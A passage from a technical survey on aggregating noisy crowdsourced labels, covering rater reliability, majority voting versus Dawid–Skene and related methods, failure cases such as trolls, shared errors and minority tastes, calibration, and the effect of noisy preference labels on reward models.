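For a rater who is right with probability p, the quantity 2√(p(1 − p)) measures how similar the rater's answers are under the two possible true labels. It is 1 for a spammer, whose answers don't depend on the true label, and 0 for a hammer, who is always right. Adding a rater to the panel multiplies the error by roughly this factor. The factor is 0.6 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.98 for one who is right 60% of the time. It therefore takes about 25 of the weaker raters to reduce the error as much as one of the stronger ones.

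Since 4p(1 − p) = 1 − (2p − 1)², each rater contributes −(1/2) log(1 − (2p − 1)²) to the sum. If every rater is close to guessing, this is about half the squared advantage, so I is about q/2. The panel then needs about (2/q) log(1/ε) raters, with a constant of 2 instead of the 32 in the earlier guarantee.

In stronger crowds, q alone no longer determines the rate. If half the panel is right 90% of the time and the other half are spammers, q = 0.32 and I is about 0.26. If all raters are equally reliable and q is still 0.32, I is only about 0.19, so the second panel needs about a third more raters to reach the same very low error.

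The theorem assumes that mI grows without limit and that no rater is so close to perfect that they alone decide the result. "Exact" refers only to the rate at which the error shrinks. If every rater is right 77% of the time, the formula (1/I) log(1/ε) gives 17 raters for an error of 5%, but a majority vote of nine is enough.

The formula is more useful for demanding targets. Gao and colleagues show that a panel can be expected to label all n tasks correctly once the number of raters, m, is somewhat above (1/I) log n. For 10,000 tasks and a panel in which half the raters are right 90% of the time and half 60%, this gives about 35 raters, compared with about 55 for majority voting.

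Gao and colleagues prove that a weighted vote achieves the best rate with estimated reliabilities instead of the true ones, if the estimates are accurate enough. One round of EM from a good starting point suffices when there are enough tasks.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the crowd. Bonald and Combes prove a lower bound for any method of estimating reliabilities from labels. In one of their hard cases, one rater is almost perfect, two others have a small advantage a, and everyone else is a spammer. The best rater's reliability can be measured only by comparison with the two weak raters. The number of tasks needed for a given precision grows roughly like 1/a⁴, so halving a multiplies it by about 16. It also grows if raters skip tasks. When each rater labels a random tenth of the tasks, any two raters have only 1% of the tasks in common, so 100 times as many tasks are needed.

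## Counterexamples: crowds that defeat aggregation

The guarantees for majority voting, EM and belief propagation require raters to be right more often than not, err independently and be equally accurate on every task. If a crowd breaks one of these conditions, extra labels may not help and can even make a wrong answer look more certain.

### A majority of trolls

You can't tell from the labels alone that most raters are wrong, which is why the proofs assume that μ is positive. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, have this problem when they estimate the share of tasks whose true label is +1. Their equation always has two solutions that sum to 1, such as 30% and 70%, and these lead EM to opposite sets of answers. They choose between them by assuming that average reliability is above one half.

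Trolls can make that assumption false. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) considers a chatbot that learns from users who label its remarks as safe or unsafe. Ilagan took 200 real remarks with known labels and simulated 50 users, five of whom labelled each remark. Honest users were wrong 5% of the time. In the most hostile crowd, 90% of users were trolls who reversed the correct label 95% of the time. A randomly chosen label from this crowd is right 14% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be right on about 2% of remarks.

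The collective quality of this crowd is nevertheless 0.81, because the trolls' labels are as informative as the honest users'. Ilagan used EM to fit a two-coin model, which sorted the remarks into two clusters but could not identify which was safe. Ilagan then recovered the labels with high accuracy by assuming that the larger cluster was safe, which was true of the data.

The same method did badly, sometimes worse than majority voting, when the trolls were lazy and replaced 95% of their labels with coin flips. In that crowd, q is about 0.08. With five labels per remark and about 20 remarks per user, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is about 0.5, below the threshold of 1 for the Karger–Oh–Shah method. Ilagan used a different algorithm, but the low value suggests that the labels contained too little consistent evidence to identify the honest users.

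The assumption that most remarks are safe can also fail, as Ilagan warns for small batches. If 30% of remarks are unsafe, about 15% of batches of ten will contain at least as many unsafe remarks as safe ones. Preference pairs may have no larger cluster, because shuffling the order of the replies gives each true label to about half the pairs.

Including a few tasks with known answers is a more general solution. Suppose a method's answers are 95% right, or 95% wrong if it has the sign reversed. Checking three of its answers against the known ones and going with the majority would identify the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

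### Errors that raters share

When most of the crowd shares a false belief, adding raters makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% of people share the belief, a vote of five random raters will be wrong 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 will be wrong 98% of the time. The larger vote also makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Someone who assumes that each rater is right 60% of the time, and who sees a typical vote of 61 to 40, would calculate odds of about 5,000 to 1 in its favour.

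Linking each rater's labels across tasks can help if the people who know the answer also do better on other tasks. Say the informed 40% are right on 95% of the other tasks and the misinformed 60% are right on 70%. Each informed person gets a log-odds weight of 2.94 and each misinformed person gets 0.85, so in a vote of 100 people the informed minority has a total weight of 118 against 51 for the majority. If both groups do equally well on the other tasks, everyone has the same weight and the majority's false answer wins.

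Aggregation can also fail when raters copy from the same source. Suppose three raters secretly copy every answer from one chatbot. They agree on every task, so each agreement average C is 1, and the formula C_ik × C_jk / C_ij gives each of them a squared advantage of 1. They appear to be perfect hammers even if the chatbot answers at random, because the one-coin model attributes any agreement beyond chance to the true label. More labels from the same three raters would not reveal the mistake, so the researcher has to prevent the copying or test the raters on tasks with known answers.

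Repeated answers from one language model have a similar problem. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 answers to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions from each of three open models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was missing from all 16 in 57% of cases, so no way of weighting the votes could have recovered it. Asking the same model for eight more answers rarely changed the result, but having it write eight programs to calculate the answer worked better. When Ma and Zhang replaced the most common answer only if at least six programs agreed on a different one, they corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

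### Surprisingly popular answers

To catch false beliefs, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) asks raters to predict how other people will answer. It then chooses the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people answered "yes". The people who answered "yes" expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who answered "no" expected to be in the minority. "Yes" therefore received fewer votes than people had predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

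It might seem simpler to ask people how confident they are. Prelec and colleagues prove that this isn't enough, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct models of two questions with opposite answers, the Philadelphia question and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is):

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Probability of yes before anyone votes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
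| Share who vote yes if yes is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share who vote yes if no is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share of yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The raters in these models know the probabilities in the second, third and fourth rows, but not which answer is right. Each rater treats their own vote as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only votes and confidence levels can get both right.

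The predictions do differ. On the Philadelphia question, a yes voter thinks there is a 2/3 chance that yes is right, and so predicts that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 of people will vote yes. A no voter predicts 5/7. Both predictions are too high because they average the true share, 2/3, with the 20/21 that would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital. On the Columbia question, the same averaging makes the predictions too low. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that finding the right answer requires knowing both how people voted and how they would have voted if another answer had been right.

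Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge questions, which Mechanical Turk workers answered. Prelec and colleagues note that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so it can be wrong if that evidence is misleading. People can also manipulate the result by submitting a dishonestly low prediction for the answer they want to win.

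The method has done less well at predicting future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students to predict 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular choice was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the majority. Among students who scored highest on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 59% for the majority. The method also did slightly better than the majority among tested experts on US elections and a knowledgeable group on basketball. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and the gains for experts were only a few predictions in each study.

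The method may help even less when the voters are language models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimate the predictions from how often the models agree instead of asking for them. They prove that, when the answer options are randomly shuffled, the right answer's average lead is no larger under this version than under majority voting. Their main analysis assumes that the models' errors are independent and that no model does worse than chance. These assumptions largely rule out the shared false beliefs that the method was meant to correct.

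Choosing the surprisingly popular answer would be a mistake if the aim is to find the consensus. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short necklace reply, but raters predict on average that 70% will. The long reply is then surprisingly popular, although most people prefer the short one.

### Specialists and rare tasks

Giving more weight to reliable raters can backfire when raters are good at different things. Gao and Zhou describe an example, credited to Nihar Shah, with two types of task and two equal groups of raters. Each group is right 80% of the time on a different type and guesses on the other. Only about √m of the m tasks belong to the rarer type.

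With 10,000 tasks, about 100 are of the rare type. If 100 raters label every task, the specialists in the common type are right on almost 80% of all tasks, and the specialists in the rare type on just over 50%. Dawid and Skene's method would therefore give them weights of about 1.37 and 0.01. On the rare tasks, almost all the weight goes to people who are guessing, so about 50 of the 100 answers are wrong. A majority vote gives the two groups equal weight and makes about six errors across all 10,000 tasks.

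Hiring more raters in the same proportions would barely help Dawid and Skene's method, because it would still give the guessers nearly all the weight. Gao and Zhou prove that majority voting's error in this example falls exponentially with the number of raters, while Dawid and Skene's method has at least a 30% chance of mislabelling at least 1/(8√m) of the tasks.

Both methods have a low overall error rate, but this could hide a serious problem. If the common tasks are about writing style and the rare ones about medicine, the weighted vote would discount the people who know medicine on the medical questions, where they are needed. When the researcher knows the topic of each task, the obvious solution is to estimate each rater's reliability separately for each topic. Otherwise the method has to infer the types of both tasks and raters. Gao and Zhou suggest adding the raters' types to the model,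 but leave open whether this would have any guarantee.

### Easy and hard tasks

Tasks can also differ in difficulty without requiring different skills. The best-known model of this is GLAD, from Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. It gives each rater an ability and each task a positive number for how easy it is. The probability that the rater is right is

σ(ability × ease), where σ again turns log-odds into a probability.

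In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on a task with an ease of 3, but only 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) compares GLAD to the Rasch model, which is similar but requires knowing the correct answers. GLAD uses EM to estimate the answers together with the abilities and difficulties.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters who labelled 1,000 images. Everyone was right on the easy half. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54% of the time. The error rate was 4.5% for GLAD, 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. (The paper says there were 25 good raters for every bad one, but majority voting would almost never fail in such a crowd. The reported errors make sense if the ratio was the other way round.)

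Easy images make bad raters look better than they are. In this simulation, a bad rater is right on 77% of all images and a good one on 97.5%, so log-odds weights based on overall accuracy would count a good rater's vote about three times as much as a bad rater's, when it should count about 18 times as much on the hard images.

GLAD doesn't solve the problem of specialists, because a rater with higher ability has a higher chance of being right on every task. It also doesn't allow for tasks that mislead most people, because anyone with positive ability has at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the task is.

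Khetan and Oh describe difficulty in terms of disagreement. Let s be the share of perfectly reliable raters who would answer +1. A rater with reliability p then gives a label whose average value is

(2s − 1)(2p − 1).

The number of labels a task needs is proportional to 1/(q(2s − 1)²). A task on which perfect raters would split 75 to 25 needs about four times as many labels as one on which they would all agree, and a task on which they would split 60 to 40 needs about 25 times as many.

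In a fixed design, the researcher must buy as many labels for the easy tasks as for the hardest ones. Khetan and Oh's adaptive scheme starts with a few labels per task, accepts the answers with the most lopsided weighted votes and buys more labels for the rest. In a simulated crowd with 30% hammers and three equally common levels of difficulty, the fixed design needed 360 labels per task to reduce the error to 0.2%, while the adaptive scheme needed about 180. The scheme uses information about the crowd and the mix of difficulties, which a researcher may have to estimate first.

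It also spends the most on the tasks where opinion is most divided. That makes sense for a blurry photograph with a definite answer, but not for two chatbot replies that people like about equally, because those labels matter least.

### Defining truth as consensus

Khetan and Oh, like Karger and colleagues, define the true label as the consensus label. Under this definition the majority cannot be wrong, but the labels stay the same. In the earlier example, where most of the crowd believed Jacob Zuma was still president of South Africa, "Zuma" would become the true label, and a chatbot trained on it would learn the same falsehood. The definition therefore suits questions of taste much better than questions of fact.

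Even for questions of taste, the consensus can be very expensive to find. If a share s of the crowd prefers one answer and s is close to one half, a majority vote needs roughly

0.68/(s − 1/2)²

independent labels to match the consensus 95% of the time. For a 52/48 split, this is about 1,700 labels. For a 51/49 split, it is about 6,800. A vote of three people matches a 52/48 consensus only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

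Linked labels can reduce the number of labels needed, but only to a point. Suppose half the raters are spammers, and the rest split 52 to 48. All the labels together split 51 to 49, so a majority vote needs about 6,800 of them. If links let the researcher exclude all the spammers, about 3,400 labels would be enough, 1,700 of them from attentive raters. Nothing can reduce that 1,700, because the remaining disagreement comes from real differences in taste.

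Getting the consensus wrong does little harm when the split is this close, because choosing the less popular reply would please 48% of people instead of 52%. Recording that opinion is almost evenly divided seems more sensible than paying for 1,700 labels to find out which side is slightly larger.

### An honest minority that looks like trolls

Methods that estimate reliability can fail badly when raters split into groups with opposing preferences. Suppose most pairs in a job differ only in length, and 60% of raters always prefer the shorter reply while 40% always prefer the longer one. Because the minority disagrees with the consensus on all these pairs, a method with linked labels would estimate their reliability at close to 0 and reverse their votes, as it would for diligent trolls. This gives the right consensus label for pairs that differ in length.

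Suppose the data also includes a pair in which one reply names Zuma as president and the other correctly names Ramaphosa. All the raters choose Ramaphosa. If three raters see this pair and two of them usually prefer longer replies, their weights are about −1, −1 and +1. The total is about −1, so the method chooses Zuma even though all three raters chose Ramaphosa. With randomly chosen raters, this would happen on about 35% of such pairs.

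Replacing negative weights with zero prevents the method from overruling a unanimous vote, but also discards the information in the trolls' labels. The method can't use the pairs about length to distinguish a minority of trolls from a minority with different tastes, because both would give the same labels. A few factual questions with known answers would separate the two groups.

### One hidden label or a split

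Most methods assume that each task has a single true label and that anyone who disagrees with it has made a mistake. Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019), in *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, imagine 210 raters, each known to be right 80% of the time, who split 110 to 100. With a ten-vote margin, the usual formula gives odds of 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of the majority's answer. But if there were one true label, these raters would make about 42 mistakes, not 100.

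Fedorova and colleagues suggest that each rater may have their own correct answer, drawn from a distribution that depends on the task. If a share s of people favour answer 1 and each rater reports their own view correctly 80% of the time, the expected share of votes for answer 1 is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s). Setting this equal to 110/210 gives s = 0.54. On this account, most raters reported their own view correctly, and opinion is split 54 to 46.

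They prove that, under this model, the usual probability is a poor estimate of the split. It approaches 0 or 1 as the number of raters grows whenever one answer is even slightly more popular, while the new estimate approaches the true share. In simulations with 20 raters per task, the typical error was about 27 percentage points for the usual estimate and 10 for the new one.

On seven real datasets, Fedorova and colleagues compared three existing methods with versions based on their assumption. The new versions chose the experts' label more often in 13 of 21 comparisons and gave better probabilities in 18. But they need enough labels to estimate a split. On photographs of smiles, the new version of GLAD did worse than the original with only three labels per photograph, and generally better with more.

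Linking the labels doesn't always remove the difficulty that Cai and Li describe, of telling inattentive users from genuine disagreement. In the formula from Khetan and Oh, the probability of each label depends only on the product of 2s − 1 and 2p − 1. This product is 0.4 both for raters who are right 70% of the time on tasks where everyone would agree and for perfect raters on tasks where opinion is split 70 to 30. If the level of agreement is the same for every task in a job, the researcher can't tell which of these crowds produced the linked labels, however many are collected. Adding some tasks with an undisputed answer would distinguish the crowds, because the first would get 30% of them wrong and the second would get them all right.

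## Tests on crowds whose correct answers are known

The counterexamples describe crowds that could exist. To learn how real crowds behave, researchers take tasks whose answers they already know, run a method on the raters' labels alone, and count its mistakes. Karger and colleagues did this first with simulated raters and then with people.

They simulated a spammer-hammer crowd with q = 0.3 that labelled 1,000 tasks, with as many labels per task (ℓ) as tasks per rater (r). The threshold (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1 therefore falls at ℓ = 1 + 1/q, or about 4.33. Their method did better than majority voting from ℓ = 5, as the theory predicts. It also beat EM, and its error was still falling exponentially at ℓ = 30.

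The simulated raters followed the one-coin model exactly, so this tests the mathematics but not whether the model describes real raters. Among crowds with a given q and no rater worse than chance, a spammer-hammer crowd is also the hardest for majority voting, because it has the lowest mean advantage.

### Comparing colours

For the tests with people, Karger and colleagues posted tasks on Mechanical Turk that showed one colour above two others. Raters had to say which of the two was more similar to the top one. The researchers determined the correct answers from distances in the Lab colour space, a standard coordinate system in which the distance between two colours is a good measure of how different they look.

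In the first test, each of ten tasks received 210 answers, and the majority agreed with the Lab distance on all ten. This is encouraging, but Lab distances are themselves a model of human perception, so they were unlikely to contradict what most people see. A question about a capital city would be a stricter test, because most of the crowd could share a false belief about the answer.

In the second test, 28 raters each answered the same 50 tasks. Karger and colleagues simulated having fewer labels by randomly keeping ℓ of the 28 labels on each task, which left each rater with about 50ℓ/28 tasks. With q estimated at about 0.175, the threshold should fall at about five labels per task, but their method began to beat majority voting at around eight.

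The gap may arise because, as in the earlier example with seven tasks per rater, crossing the threshold isn't enough to beat majority voting. By the signal-to-noise ratio used there, the two methods would perform equally well at eight labels if the raters' mean accuracy were about 65%. That is possible, because q = 0.175 allows a mean accuracy anywhere from 59% to 71% if nobody is worse than chance, so the gap is compatible with the one-coin model. A wrong estimate of q probably doesn't explain the gap, since q would have to be about 0.10 to put the threshold at eight.

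It is also compatible with the model being wrong. The theory assumes that all colour pairs are equally hard to judge, which is presumably false. The small number of tasks may also be the cause. With eight labels per task, each rater has 14 of the 50 tasks, so the paths between tasks and raters meet again almost immediately, while the theory requires them to branch like a tree. One test can't show which of these explanations is right.

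Subsampling shows how each method's error changes with the number of labels for this crowd and these tasks, including the effect of any mistakes the raters share. It is much weaker evidence about other crowds, because every subsample draws on the same 28 people. It also assumes that someone who answers 50 questions would have answered the first nine the same way if there had been only nine. Because every rater answered every question, ℓ and r rise together, so the test can't separate the effect of more labels per task from that of more tasks per rater.

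Ok and colleagues subsampled the same colour data and 76 raters' answers to 462 questions about which of two events in a text came first. On both datasets, the version of belief propagation that estimates the distribution of reliabilities from the labels did better than the other practical methods and came close to the paper's bound on the best possible result. The Karger–Oh–Shah method did poorly on the questions about events, which Ok and colleagues attribute to having too few labels per task to cross the threshold. The bound treats each rater's measured accuracy as a fixed reliability, so a method that allowed for hard tasks might still beat it.

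### The standard benchmarks

For years, researchers compared methods on a few datasets from Mechanical Turk. In the bluebird data, raters distinguish two similar species in photographs. The textual entailment data ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the TREC data ask whether a document is relevant to a search. Ibrahim and colleagues reprint the following error rates from *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019):

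| | Bluebirds | Entailment | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 800 | 19,033 |
| Raters | 39 | 164 | 762 |
| Majority voting | 21.29% | 10.31% | 34.85% |
| Dawid and Skene | 12.03% | 7.25% | 30.02% |
| Best method | 8.33% | 7.12% | 29.23% |
| Karger–Oh–Shah | 11.11% | 39.75% | 51.95% |

Linked labels clearly helped on all three datasets. Most of the gain came from Dawid and Skene's method, which was already 40 years old. On the entailment data, the best method made 57 mistakes and Dawid and Skene's made 58. The difference was larger on the bluebirds, where majority voting got 23 photographs wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 13 and the best method 9.

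The row for the best method is also flattering, because it picks the winner after looking at the answers. The winner on the bluebirds, minimax entropy, allows for differences between tasks as well as raters, but it came behind Dawid and Skene's method on the other two datasets. A researcher with a new job and no answer key wouldn't know which to choose. (The original 2019 table gives minimax entropy an error of 91.61% on TREC, where the reprint has 30.89%. The first number is probably a mistake, since reversing every answer would then beat all the other methods by more than 20 percentage points.)

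The Karger–Oh–Shah method, which had the strongest guarantee of its time, did worse than coin flips on TREC. Its theorem doesn't cover crowds in which raters choose how much to do. Because a rater's score is a sum over tasks, someone who labels 400 tasks gets about 20 times the weight of an equally reliable person who labels 20. On the bluebirds, every rater labelled every photograph, so this problem didn't arise, and the method did well. The other two results are a reason not to apply it to data that somebody else has already collected.

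EM can fail just as badly. In one test in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, simple machine classifiers act as the raters and label the mushroom dataset mentioned earlier. When each classifier labelled a random half of the mushrooms, majority voting mislabelled 0.57% of them. Dawid and Skene's method mislabelled 47.99% when it started from majority voting, roughly the error from calling every mushroom edible, but only 0.19% with a better starting point. The starting point hardly mattered in the simulations described earlier, so its importance evidently depends on the data.

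More recent comparisons are less favourable to elaborate methods. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li (2019) found that existing methods beat simple baselines only when tasks had three or fewer labels or when many raters were unreliable. On datasets with five or more labels per task and mostly good raters, which are common, most methods did worse than majority voting. This fits the theory, because weighting helps little when raters are about equally reliable. Dawid and Skene's method still beat majority voting on NetEaseCrowd, a dataset introduced in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), with an error of 5.2% against 7.3%. In *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019), each of the more advanced methods performed best on some combination of dataset, number of raters and number of tasks.

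Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested methods from the statistics of exams, which treat raters as test takers and tasks as questions. In the simplest version, a rater is right with probability σ(ability − difficulty), so even an able rater can do worse than chance on a hard enough task, unlike in GLAD. These models gave the best results on four of six datasets, but by small margins.

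They also checked whether raters' reliability can be estimated from labels alone, as all the methods in this family require. They estimated each rater's ability with and without the correct answers, and the two sets of estimates correlated strongly on five of the six datasets. The exception had only three labels per image. Estimates of task difficulty were less dependable.

Wullschleger and colleagues report the accuracy of both the average rater and the majority vote, which allows a rough test of whether raters err independently. In the entailment data, the average rater was right 83.6% of the time, and each task had ten labels. If each label independently had that chance of being right, the majority would be wrong on about 0.8% of tasks, but it was wrong on 10.7%. The average counts each rater once, however few labels they gave, so some busy and careless raters may explain part of the difference.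 They could explain all of it only if the share of correct labels were as low as about 69%. Shared mistakes on hard sentences seem a likelier explanation for much of the gap.

The same calculation is much more accurate for a set of film reviews that raters marked as positive or negative. The average rater was right 77.1% of the time, and tasks had between five and six labels. If raters made errors independently, the majority vote would be wrong about 8% of the time, and it was actually wrong 11.5% of the time. How much extra labels help therefore depends heavily on the kind of question, even when the raters come from the same marketplace.

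### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Error rates count a wrong answer the same whether the method gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Someone deciding which labels to recheck needs the probabilities to be right as well. Singer and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 39 datasets with human raters, using a measure called expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps:

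calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a method gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers a confidence of 60%, of which 28 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 70% in the second, so both gaps are 10 percentage points and the calibration error is 10%. The method is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, which the single number doesn't reveal.

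Across the 39 datasets, the average calibration error was 12.0% for majority voting and 13.6% for Dawid and Skene's method, which was overconfident. Majority voting was underconfident because a share of votes understates the evidence from independent raters, as in the earlier example of a four-to-one vote. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the crowd grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the average rater approaches perfect accuracy.

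Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident. Singer and colleagues also had 11 language models answer the 800 entailment questions, and the table sets their results beside the earlier figures for people:

| Calibration error | Majority voting | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Language models | 1.5% | 8.9% |

The independence assumption would produce overconfidence because the method multiplies the odds from each label as if every label were new evidence. Suppose ten raters form five pairs, and the two members of a pair always give the same answer. If each rater is right 75% of the time and the vote is eight to two, multiplying the odds gives 3⁶, or 729 to 1. But the ten labels represent only five separate opinions, split four to one, so the correct odds are 3³, or 27 to 1.

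This can happen even when raters don't copy each other. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on easy tasks and 55% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A method that ignores difficulty would estimate their accuracy at 75% and give the majority answer in a seven-to-three vote a probability of almost 99%. But a vote that close nearly always comes from a hard task, and the majority in such votes is right only about 70% of the time.

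The vote share in that example is also 70%, so majority voting would look well calibrated on such tasks. Something similar may explain the low figure of 1.5% for the language models. Ten of the 11 were small open models from three families, and they may well have tended to get the same questions wrong. Singer and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they name the independence assumption as a limitation of their theory. They also note that they had only two datasets labelled by language models.

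Shared errors probably explain only part of the overconfidence. The other suggested cause, that EM treats its reliability estimates as exact, does more harm when there are few labels. On the six human datasets with at least 1,000 tasks and an average of at least ten labels per task, the calibration error of Dawid and Skene's method was only 5.4%, while majority voting's stayed at 12.3%. If shared errors were the only cause, more labels should not help so much. Six datasets are too few to say how much each cause contributes.

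Temperature scaling corrects the log-odds by dividing them all by a constant. In the example with five pairs, dividing by 2 turns 729 to 1 into the correct 27 to 1. Across the 39 datasets, this reduced the calibration error of Dawid and Skene's method from 13.6% to 5.9%, but reduced that of majority voting only from 12.0% to 10.6%. Choosing the constant requires some tasks with known answers, so a researcher starting a new job would have to include a few.

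### Jobs without an answer key

Researchers build benchmarks from questions that somebody can answer with authority, such as the species of a bird. But *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* describes crowdsourcing as standard where the truth is subjective or too expensive to obtain, such as in medical diagnosis and content moderation. The benchmarks therefore leave out many of the jobs that matter most, and there is no reason to expect the same error rates on those jobs.

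A benchmark with one right answer per task also can't penalise a method for treating a minority taste as incompetence. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability scores could be biased against raters with valid minority views. Marking down dissenters is usually correct when raters label photographs of birds, but it may not be when they compare chatbot replies. A method that did so would still score well against an answer key that lists only the majority's choice.

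Researchers could test how well a method recovers the consensus on questions of taste, using the design of the first colour test. They could ask 210 people about each pair of replies, use the majority's choice as the answer key, and see how often the method recovers that choice from three or five labels. With 210 votes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the key would be reliable only for pairs on which opinion splits more widely than about 57 to 43.

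## Training experiments: models that learn from unreliable raters

The tests so far measured how many tasks a method labelled correctly. Developers usually want labels for training a model, and the model can do some of the aggregating itself, even when each task has only one label from a rater of unknown skill.

### Learning from one label per task

Suppose 101 photographs show the same species of bird in similar poses, and a different stranger has labelled each one. If the strangers are right 60% of the time, each label is weak evidence about its photograph. But a model that can't distinguish the photographs has to give them all the same label, and the label most of the strangers chose is right about 98% of the time. In effect, the model takes a majority vote of 101 raters who each labelled a different photograph, instead of raters who all labelled the same one.

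More generally, take all the tasks that look alike to the model, and let s be the share whose true label is +1. If raters' mistakes don't depend on the task, the share of +1 labels is

1/2 + μ(s − 1/2).

With μ = 0.3 and s = 0.9, 62% of the labels are +1. Coin flips have reduced the lead over one half from 40 percentage points to 12, but the more common label is still the right one, as it is whenever μ is positive. Because the lead shrinks by a factor of μ, detecting it takes on the order of 1/μ² times as many labels, or about 11 times as many here.

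This works only if the model pools similar tasks instead of memorising each label, and if the raters' mistakes are unrelated to anything the model can detect. If many raters pick the longer reply without reading either, the model will learn that longer replies are better, and more labels will strengthen the error.

### What coin flips cost a reward model

A reward model has to learn how much better one reply is, as well as which one is better, and coin flips do more damage there. Start from the Bradley–Terry model that Liu and colleagues describe, and write Δ for the true difference in score between replies A and B. Suppose a share q of raters are attentive and prefer A with probability σ(Δ), while the rest flip coins. (These attentive raters are softer than true hammers, who would always pick the higher-scoring reply.) The probability that a random rater prefers A is then

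qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2.

Since σ(Δ) is always below 1, this probability is always below (1 + q)/2, however large Δ is. The log-odds of choosing A are therefore always below

ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.3, the limit is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. A crowd of true hammers and spammers would produce exactly this value for every pair, so the labels would show which reply was better but not by how much.

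The table gives the log-odds that a model would learn by matching the raters' choices on each pair:

| True score difference | q = 0.3 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 2.14 |
| Limit | 0.62 | 2.20 |

Small differences shrink to roughly q times their original size, and large ones shrink proportionally much more. A serious flaw worth 5 points should count ten times as much as a small one worth 0.5, but with q = 0.3 it counts only about four times as much.

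This affects the chatbot because training balances the score against a penalty for straying from the starting model. If τ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(difference/τ), where the difference is A's score minus B's. With τ = 1, a difference of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, and a difference of 0.61 multiplies them by 1.8. Making τ about eight times smaller would give the serious flaw its full effect, but the small flaw would then count more than twice as much as it should.

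The limit applies to the choices on a single pair, and a reward model can exceed it slightly because it gives each reply one score. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. With q = 0.3, the log-odds in the labels are 0.47 for each of these pairs and 0.60 for A against C. No set of scores can match all three, because the first two differences add up to 0.93 rather than 0.60. If each pair gets the same number of labels, the best compromise has differences of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.71, compared with true differences of 2, 2 and 4.

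### Rating raters by their agreement with the model

If the labels are linked, a researcher can try to find the coin-flippers and discount them. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, showed how to do this even with one label per task. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Treat the model's predictions as the true labels, and count how often each rater agrees with them.
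3. Use these counts as the raters' error rates to calculate how probable each answer to each task is, given the labels it received.
4. Retrain the model, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability.

Steps 2 to 4 can then start again with the better model, although two rounds of training were enough in their experiments. The calculation in step 3 is the same as in Dawid and Skene's method, but that method doesn't work when each task has only one label, because it begins by taking the majority vote on each task as the answer. Every rater then agrees with the majority on every task and appears to make no errors.

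The model solves this problem by acting as a second rater on every task. If it is right with probability m, a rater is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, their agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2m − 1)(2p − 1).

A model that is right 80% of the time agrees with a hammer on 80% of tasks and with a spammer on 50%. If each rater has labelled 100 tasks, chance moves these rates by only four or five percentage points, so the two are easy to tell apart.

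A model that has memorised its training labels would agree with every rater, so its predictions could not be used to tell which raters are reliable. Khetan and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming new tasks in each round. In their experiments, however, the model predicted labels for the tasks it had trained on, so they relied on it fitting correct labels more closely than wrong ones.

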